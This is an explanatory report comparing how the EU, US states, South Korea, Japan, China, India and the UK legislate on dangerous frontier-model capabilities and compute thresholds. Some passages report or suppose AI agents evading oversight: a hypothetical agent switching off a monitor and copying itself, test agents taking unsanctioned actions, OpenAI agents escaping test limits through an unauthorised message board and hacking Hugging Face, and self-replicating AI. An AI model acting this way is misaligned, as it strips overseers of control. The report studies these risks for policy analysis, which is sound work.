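# How national AI laws address dangerous capabilities of frontier models

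## Frontier models, dangerous capabilities and the parts of a law

Since 2024, the European Union, South Korea and three US states have passed laws that place safety duties on the companies behind the most capable AI models. Legislators worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems on a large scale, or act in ways that its developer can no longer stop. Many other governments have expressed the same worry in declarations, strategies and voluntary agreements, but a company can ignore a strategy without legal penalty. Even within a statute, the passage that describes the danger may have no connection to the passages that impose duties. Distinguishing descriptions of danger from legal duties requires some technical and legal vocabulary.

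### Models and what they can do

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as answering customer emails, writing code and summarising medical papers, and other companies can build it into their own products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines frontier models as the most capable subset of general-purpose models. Legislators want a measurable threshold, so most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The threshold differs from law to law. The company that trains the model is its developer, or "provider" in EU law.

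A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm. Suppose someone wants to grow a pathogen and has failed twice because the culture keeps dying. A textbook will not explain what went wrong in that particular flask, but an experienced microbiologist or a model might. Uplift is the difference between what this person can do with the model and without it. Specialists call it CBRN uplift when the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. California's legislators built that comparison into their statute. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from other sources.

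In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Criminals could use this skill for cyberattacks, but engineers could also use it to patch the vulnerabilities, so it is hard to remove the danger and keep the benefit.

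Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent with a long computing job to finish might switch off a monitoring program that keeps pausing it, then copy itself to another machine. Tests have produced milder behaviour of this kind. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen events across ten test runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An unsanctioned action is not yet a loss of control, since people may still be able to stop the agent.

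Developers train a model on a vast amount of data and then find out what it can do, rather than programming abilities like these one at a time. An emergent capability is one that the developer neither designed nor foresaw. Legislators cannot write a precise rule against an ability that nobody has seen. Testing before release helps, but testers mostly find what they think to look for. EU legislators acknowledged in *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's site for the AI Act, that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only once the model is on the market. By then, many products may contain the model and inherit its capabilities.

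Lawmakers have relied on indirect ways to identify dangerous capabilities. They use the amount of computing power used to train a model as a rough proxy for its abilities, though the two are only loosely related. Incident reports are meant to reveal unexpected capabilities. The California legislature required them so that the government could respond if advanced capabilities emerged that threatened the public.

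### Capability and use

A law can regulate what a model is able to do or what people use it for, and this choice determines who has to act and when. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses, and it would be on that list whether it ran on a frontier model or a far simpler one. But a model sold as an office assistant could also be able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Rules for office assistants would not address this danger, and a ban on making nerve agents would apply only once somebody tried to make one.

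According to Schwab and colleagues, authorities that prohibit a capability need someone to evaluate the model in advance, those that prohibit a use must police conduct, and those that prohibit a harmful outcome must rely on incident reports and liability after the event. The argument for regulating the model itself is that the danger exists before anyone chooses a use, and that companies further down the chain can neither see it nor fix it. The argument against is that a capability is not itself a harm, since knowledge that helps a poisoner also helps a toxicologist, and that a rule about capability burdens the developer before anyone has done anything wrong.

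Most AI laws began by regulating how AI is used, for three reasons. Older AI systems each did one thing, so describing a system's use also gave a fair description of what it could do. Regulators for medicine, banking and employment already existed and knew the firms. And a country with no frontier developer has little control over how a foreign company trains a model, but it can regulate what companies sell to its residents.

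The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, as a set of risk tiers for particular uses. In 2023, negotiators hurried to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act now bans some uses, regulates others as high-risk, and sets rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable models. Although the rules on models were added later, they are being enforced before those on high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office began enforcing the rules on models on 2 August 2026, while a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk uses to 2 December 2027.

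South Korea has a smaller version of the same arrangement. Most duties in its AI Framework Act apply to "high-impact" AI in listed areas such as drinking water, nuclear materials and loan screening, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table*. One article adds a safety duty for systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

The US state laws on frontier models regulate the model directly, though not on the basis of capability alone. An earlier version of California's bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but late amendments folded that definition into the one for "catastrophic risk", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The resulting definition combines harm with model behavior, covering mass casualties or very large property damage only when they arise from a short list of things a model does, such as giving expert-level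 help with a CBRN weapon. Large developers must still publish how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk.

### The parts of a legal text

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, usually called the RAISE Act, is short enough to show every part of a law. The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), opens with legislative findings. Finding 7 records a concern that advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. This is an explanatory statement, which gives the legislature's reasons. A court may consult it to interpret an unclear word elsewhere in the law, but it imposes no obligations. EU laws instead have recitals, which are numbered paragraphs before the articles. *Recital 110*, on the same European Commission site, mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves",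 but that sentence alone doesn't require providers to do anything.

The next part of a law defines its terms. Section 1420 of the RAISE Act, for example, defines "catastrophic risk" to include harm from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A definition has no effect by itself, but it helps determine the meaning of every later sentence that uses the term.

Section 1421 imposes a duty, marked by the verb "shall". A large frontier developer shall write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which is a written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A power belongs to an authority and usually comes with "may". Section 1429, for example, authorises an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to make further rules. Under section 1427, which sets the penalty, the attorney general may sue for up to $1 million for a first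 violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Lawyers call duties, powers and penalties operative provisions, to distinguish them from text that only explains.

New York's law addresses the concern in finding 7 with a definition and a duty backed by a fine. Section 1422 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty in section 1427 covers only *large* frontier developers, a class that depends on revenue. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident therefore breaks the law but does not face that penalty.

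### The ladder of legal force

The kind of document matters as much as its wording. Statutes, which legislatures pass, rank highest. The EU counterpart is the regulation, and the AI Act is one, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Decrees and administrative rules rank below statutes. Ministries and agencies make them under powers that a statute gives them, and they are also binding and often contain the detail. South Korea's legislature applied its safety duty to systems above a certain amount of compute but left the number to an enforcement decree, so a company needs both documents to know whether the duty applies to it.

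A code of practice ranks below a law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in detail how providers can meet the broad duties in the AI Act, and Article 55 of the Act allows them to rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Schwab and colleagues stress that following the code does not discharge the duty, and that the code binds only the companies that signed it. A provider that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way. Codes rank above guidance, in which an authority explains what it regards as good practice, and national strategies, in which a government sets out what it hopes to do. Codes, guidance and strategies are all soft law, which means no authority can penalise a company simply for ignoring them.

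US executive orders do not fit neatly into this hierarchy. A president issues them without Congress to direct federal agencies. They can bind private companies only where an existing statute authorizes it, and the next president can revoke them by signing another order.

A statute does not necessarily have much force. The Future of Privacy Forum found no penalties in Japan's AI Promotion Act, only the prospect of public naming. Binding laws also contain voluntary provisions. In California, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold.

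### From Bletchley to the first laws

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies tell the federal government when they trained models above a compute threshold, how they protected those models, and what their safety tests found. The order described the models of concern as those that might lower the barrier to CBRN weapons for non-experts, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Two days later, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

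President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, which ended the reporting duty. According to CSIS, most US state bills took the order's compute threshold as their reference point, and EU negotiators, who were working on their own chapter at about the same time, used it as a benchmark. The dangers named in the order also reappear, with little change, in the state definitions of catastrophic risk.

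The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. That September, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a much tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. South Korea enacted its Framework Act in January 2025. Newsom signed a lighter bill, S.B. 53, on 29 September 2025. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version, much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and went further than either state by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

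CSIS observes that the strictest state bills failed, while those that matched existing industry practice became law. Federal policy followed a similar pattern after Mythos. The White House briefly explored government review of the most capable systems before release, but the executive order it issued in June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement.

As of early December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, but the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor by a further year.

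| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Legal form | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | EU regulation | 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 |
| European Union | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code | July 2025 |
| United States (federal) | Order on government access to models before release | Executive order | June 2026 |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53) | State statute | 1 January 2026 |
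| New York | RAISE Act | State statute | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | State statute | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| China | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | Administrative rules | 15 August 2023 |
| South Korea | AI Framework Act | Statute | 22 January 2026 |
| South Korea | Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act | Decree | 22 January 2026 |
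| United Kingdom | A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation | White paper | March 2023 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Statute | 4 June 2025; in full from 1 September 2025 |

### Six questions for any AI law

1. Does the text name the danger, and does the name appear in an operative provision or only among the reasons?
2. Which models and which companies fall under it?
3. Must the developer test the model for dangerous capabilities, or only describe whatever testing it chooses to do?
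4. Must the developer report anything, to whom, and how soon?
5. Can an authority stop a release, or withdraw a model that is already out?
6. Does anyone enforce the duties, with what penalty, and from what date?

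## Finding the stated concern in recitals, findings and official statements

To answer the first of the six questions, a reader has to find the passage where lawmakers explain what worries them. It is in the recitals of the EU's AI Act and in the legislative findings of the California and New York laws. The South Korean and Japanese statutes have short clauses on purposes and principles instead. In countries without a law on frontier models, such as the United Kingdom and India, the concern appears in guidelines, plans and speeches.

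### What legal weight the reasons carry

The EU treaties oblige legislators to give reasons for every legal act, so the AI Act begins with 180 recitals. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital may help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it added that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the articles. A recital can therefore help to resolve an ambiguity in an article, but it cannot change a clear article or make up for a missing one.

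The verb is a quick way to tell a recital from an article in the EU AI Act. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that a provider "should notify the AI Office" within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for the strictest rules. Article 52 gives the same instruction with "shall". Only the article is binding, so a provider that fails to notify the office breaches Article 52.

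In the official print of California's S.B. 53, the paragraphs before the line "The people of the State of California do enact as follows" are a digest, a summary by the legislature's lawyers with sentences that begin "This bill would". The digest is easy to quote by mistake because it is often clearer than the law itself, but legislators did not enact it. The findings come after that line, so legislators did vote on them, but they are in section 1, and the text added to the state's Business and Professions Code begins in section 2.

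In California, statements of intent outside the codes can help a court interpret a statute, but they do not confer powers, determine rights or widen the statute's scope. The state's Supreme Court explained this in *People v. Canty* (2004), a case about who qualified for drug treatment instead of jail.

Findings also matter if a company challenges the law itself. A developer might argue that compulsory safety reports violate its freedom of speech. The state would then point to the findings as evidence of a real public interest. Judges give such findings some weight but don't have to accept them.

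The purpose clauses in South Korea's and Japan's laws are numbered articles that courts can use to interpret the rest of the statute, but they don't require companies to do anything. A strategy or speech has even less effect, since there may be no statute for it to help interpret. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that definitions of general-purpose AI are concentrated in guidance and strategy documents. Only 22 percent of the provisions they recorded are in binding law.

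The main texts name quite different dangers:

| Text | Legal weight | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recitals 110 and 111 | Aid to interpretation | CBRN; cyberattacks; loss of control; self-replication; models that train other models; capabilities that become clear only after release |
| California S.B. 53, findings | Aid to interpretation | Hacking; biological attacks; loss of control; capabilities that emerge later |
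| New York RAISE Act, findings | Aid to interpretation | "Catastrophic risks" in general; capabilities that emerge later |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act, purpose clause | Aid to interpretation | None |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act, basic principles | Aid to interpretation | Crime; leaks of personal data; copyright infringement |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance | CBRN; cyberattacks; loss of control; self-replication; sudden jumps in capability |
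| United States, AI Action Plan | Policy | CBRN and explosives; cyberattacks |
| India, AI Governance Guidelines | Guidance | Cyberattacks; loss of control |
| United Kingdom, prime minister's statement | Political statement | AI that improves AI; loss of control; cyberattacks |

### The EU's recitals

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act site, begins with broad effects such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It then lists more specific risks, which the legislators describe as ones that "international approaches have so far identified". Models could lower "barriers to entry" for weapons, help to find and exploit cyber vulnerabilities, control physical systems, interfere with critical infrastructure, copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias and disinformation, and nothing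 in the recital indicates that the legislators ranked them lower.

The words "so far" leave the list open, which makes it easier to argue later that a new danger belongs on it. The reference to training other models comes closest to describing AI that improves AI. But the recital doesn't describe the process that alarms many officials in 2026, in which each model builds a better one.

Recital 111 covers how general-purpose AI models are classified as posing systemic risk. In Mishcon de Reya's hosted copy of this European Commission text, "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. This standard is relative. A model that could help with a nerve agent in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, when it may be far behind the best models. The recital also allows a model to be classified this way because of its reach in the EU market.

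Recital 112 explains the notification procedure without naming any danger. According to the recital, the deadline is early because developers reserve computing power well before training, so they can tell in advance that a model will cross the threshold.

### Following loss of control from recital 110 to Article 55

A reader who wants to know whether EU law requires a developer to deal with the risk of losing control of its model can start with recital 110, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This means that a model might pursue something other than what people wanted, and they might be unable to correct it. The phrase illustrates what "systemic risks" means, so the next step is to look for that term in the articles.

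Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

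Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks. Two more recitals give the reasons for these duties. *Recital 114*, published by the European Commission, introduces the additional obligations for these providers. *Recital 115*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that providers "should assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", which Article 55 makes mandatory.

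The Act requires developers to address loss of control only if it is a systemic risk, and recital 110 is the best evidence that it is. A provider could still argue that a model escaping human control is speculative rather than "reasonably foreseeable", and that a recital cannot broaden a definition. The first argument was easier to make in 2024, before developers and government testers had published accounts of agents acting against real systems without permission.

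The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists four risks that companies that signed its safety chapter must always treat as systemic: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It mentions self-replication and models that improve other models as possible sources of loss of control. The voluntary code thus covers the concern from recital 110 in more detail than the recital does, while the articles leave it out. A provider that has not signed must rely on the definition and the recital.

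### The findings in California and New York

Finding (j) of California's S.B. 53, in AGORA's copy, refers to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the longer history behind this finding, connecting the bill to S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and to the expert group he convened afterwards to write a policy framework.

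New York's legislators copied many of California's findings but left parts out. Finding 7 in the New York State Senate's text is almost word for word California's finding (j), but it ends at "catastrophic risks", before the examples. On capabilities that emerge later, California's legislators wrote that incident reports would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", while New York's wrote only "monitor effectively". New York's legislators also dropped California's warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

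New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control, as California's does. But New York explains these concerns less fully, and the word "biological" doesn't appear in its findings. A search of the findings alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the legislature wasn't worried about biological weapons.

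The opposite mistake is to treat a finding as a description of what the law covers. California's finding refers to hacking in general, but the definition counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step fits the finding but would probably fall outside that part of the definition. On weapons, the definition is broader than the finding, because the finding mentions only biological attacks and the definition also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

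Both legislatures also declared that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections contain no general duty of care that a court could apply.

New York's history shows that the amount of explanation in a law is a poor guide to its strength. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, has no findings. Yet it prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required a testing procedure that covered whether the model could evade control or "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the danger. This last item was a rare case of operative text addressing the concern about AI that builds AI.

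In the memorandum she published when she signed the bill, Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her stated concern was about the law rather than the models. The rewritten act has ten findings about AI and its risks, but it contains neither the prohibition nor the item on creating another frontier model.

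### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Framework Act, also translated as the AI Basic Act, is the clearest example of a law that imposes a duty without naming a catastrophe. Its purpose clause covers the sound development of AI, public trust in it, people's rights and dignity, their quality of life and the country's competitiveness. The official reasons published with the Act are similar, and don't mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the possibility that a model could develop unforeseen abilities. The closest passage is in Article 12, on the national AI safety institute, which describes AI safety in terms of protecting people's lives, bodies and property from AI-related dangers.

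Article 32 nonetheless requires companies whose systems exceed the compute threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents. But it does not specify which risks. A company could check its model for discrimination and service failures and never test whether it helps people to make pathogens. If the ministry objected, it would have no equivalent of recital 110 to cite.

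The Korean Act's open wording does have advantages. It excludes no danger, including those nobody has thought of yet, and the ministry can name particular dangers in guidance without an amendment to the Act. The compute threshold also suggests that legislators had more in mind than bias or faulty products, since those concerns alone would have given them little reason to single out systems trained with enormous amounts of computing power.

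In Japan, lawmakers named some harms but attached no comparable safety duty to them. The basic principles in Article 3 of the AI Promotion Act state that improper development or use of AI could encourage crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Existing Japanese law already covers these everyday harms in some form. The AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted under the Act in December 2025, lists more harms, from false outputs and excessive dependence on AI to cyberattacks, which it treats as a security risk. The plan guides the work of ministries but does not bind developers.

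### China, the US federal government and India

Some of the most dramatic official language comes from China. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework covers AI-assisted cyberattacks and the risk that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Few Western governments have officially published anything as stark as its scenario in which AI makes a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control.

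The framework is soft law, however. The Interim Measures of 2023 bind companies, but they mainly cover the content AI services generate, training data and users' rights. The framework is good evidence of what Chinese officials and their advisers worry about, and it may indicate what future standards will contain, but it is a poor guide to what a Chinese developer must do today.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is mostly about building data centres, removing regulation and competing with China, but a passage near the end says the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks. It names cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, but not loss of control. Another passage comes close to the idea of emergent capabilities when it says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular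 output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. The plan treats this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence, and recommends more research. Its recommendations, including one to evaluate frontier models, are addressed to federal agencies and impose no obligations on developers.

A later statement can also depart from an earlier one without formally replacing it. In September 2026, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The post did not withdraw the Action Plan, but it is a reason to be careful about treating either document as the US government's settled view.

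India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They list loss of control as a category of risk, alongside malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The guidelines also state that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws can deal with many of the risks.

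### The United Kingdom and the proposed Manchester Compact

British officials moved towards much stronger language in the second half of 2026. In July, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister about it on 4 September. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient or the government was considering new statutory requirements. The letter placed no new obligation on developers.

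On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point. He emphasised the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), this could happen "in ways that we can't fully understand or guarantee we could control". Of these official texts, Burnham's statement gives recursive self-improvement the most prominence. It also covers cyberattacks, because investigators suspected that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. It doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons.

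Burnham relied on a letter dated 29 November from the AI Security Institute (2026), which the government published the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham's own account, quoted by ABC News, is more cautious than the headlines. In it, the institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

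The prime minister's proposed response is a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes the G20 countries will sign at a summit in November 2027. As the Prime Minister's Office describes them, its four guardrails are:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
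- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The middle two guardrails resemble duties that some US states have already enacted. The first is harder to turn into law, because a legislature can require a developer to try to keep control of a model but cannot ensure that a reliable method exists. If the institute is right about current methods, nobody can yet promise to meet that guardrail for much more capable systems.

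For now, the British statement uses the language of soft law. Burnham has "asked" AI companies to be transparent and is "offering" them the institute's help with evaluations. The one bill the statement promises, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, concerns the security of essential services, data centres and IT providers rather than the capabilities of frontier models. G20 agreements are political commitments, so even a signed compact would bind a developer only where a legislature had written its terms into national law.

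## Working out which models, companies and harms a law covers

Most laws on frontier models first identify them by the amount of computation used in training. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26, ten times higher, in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. Exceeding it doesn't always mean that all of a law's duties apply. A provider in the EU can argue that its model is an exception, the US states reserve most duties for companies with large revenues, and South Korea adds conditions about the technology and its risks.

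| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Can officials add a single model below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None on company size; provider may rebut | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 | Most duties need annual revenue above $500 million | No |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology; risk of broad and serious effects | No |

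These figures are total numbers of operations. A slow data centre running for a year can perform as many as a fast one running for a month, and the laws treat the two alike. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the Korean threshold in operations "per second", an easy error because engineers rate chips that way.

### The European Union

EU law has two definitions, and the broader one contains the other. Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, the broader category, a general-purpose AI model, is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. This applies whether the company sells access to the model or lets people download it. The article sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission gave a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines. A model is probably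 general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A program that only plays chess is not covered, however much compute its developer used to train it.

The stricter duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which officials judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. Its provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

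The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model
- the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
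- benchmark results, including how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Counting users reveals nothing about what a model can do, but reach is part of the EU's idea of systemic risk.

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a model with a modest amount of extra data, takes far less compute.

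### California, New York and Illinois

The three states use nearly identical definitions. In AGORA's copy of California's S.B. 53, a frontier model is a "foundation model" whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification.

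A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. A company can therefore fall under the law on the first day of a training run, months before the model is finished. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must write a safety framework. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

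Under a revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but hardly any customers could train one of the world's most capable models and remain in the lighter tier. The test includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation can't count only its own sales. The EU has no revenue test for its systemic-risk duties.

The New York State Senate's text limits the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state only for their academic research on AI. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 has been superseded. According to CSIS, that version required at least $100 million of compute as well as 10^26 operations, with a separate tier for cheaper models derived from larger ones. Summaries that give those dollar figures are therefore out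 of date.

Illinois's enacted law has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. It defines a frontier developer a little more simply, as a person who trains or starts training a frontier model with enough compute to meet the threshold.

It is hard to find out how many models these laws cover, because developers often keep their training compute secret. CSIS relies on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that California's main duties would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. That is almost certainly too few companies, since Epoch AI can count only the models whose compute it can estimate. In a July 2026 comparison of the EU and state laws, the evaluation organisation METR also names Google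 and Anthropic among the companies those laws govern. Schwab and colleagues place France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below California's threshold, based on estimates available in July 2026.

### South Korea

South Korea's president signed the Enforcement Decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, one day before the Framework Act took effect. The draft had combined the compute threshold with criteria that the science minister would announce, as Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes it. The conditions now in force appear in BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a letter to the ministry from a trade group for software companies. A system must meet all of them:

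- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations.
- Its developer built it, and a company operates it, with state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It risks broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The condition about risk is somewhat circular. Article 32 of the Act requires a company to identify and assess risks, but the company needs some view of those risks to tell whether Article 32 applies. A developer that wants to avoid the duty could decide that its model poses no broad and serious risk, and never carry out the assessment that might prove it wrong.

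In 2026 the ministry also consulted on a draft notice about how companies should count compute. The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation, but lets a company leave out computation that didn't materially improve the model's performance. BSA complains that "materially" is undefined. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, draft guidelines let companies calculate the total using theoretical estimates, empirical or statistical methods, or hardware logs.

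In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model, Korean or foreign, had reached 10^26 operations. But the three models that Epoch AI estimates did reach that level were already on the market by then. Either the report or the estimates must be wrong, and outsiders can't tell which without the developers' records.

### When one company modifies another's model

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it for anyone to download. A second company then trains it further with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26.

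Under the Korean draft notice, a company that substantially changes another developer's model would bear all the duties in Article 32 if the model met the other conditions, and the original developer would have none. BSA objects that this puts the whole burden on the company that knows least about how the model was developed, since it has no access to the original training data or test results. BSA wants the modifier to be responsible only for risks that its own changes create.

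In the EU, the original developer is already far above the threshold. The second company has added only a sixth as much compute as the original developer used, so it doesn't become the provider of a new model.

California's text is harder to apply. The finished model passes 10^26 if both companies' training counts. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used that much. On this reading, no frontier developer is responsible for the model under S.B. 53. A court might instead count the original run towards the second company's total, because the same section includes "the original training run" in the calculation.

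### Estimating training compute

Outsiders can estimate the compute of a model's main training run with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. To predict each token in its training data, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

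For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25. This is above the EU's threshold and below the others.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | EU line (10^25) | US state and Korean line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
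| 1 trillion, with 50 billion active | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

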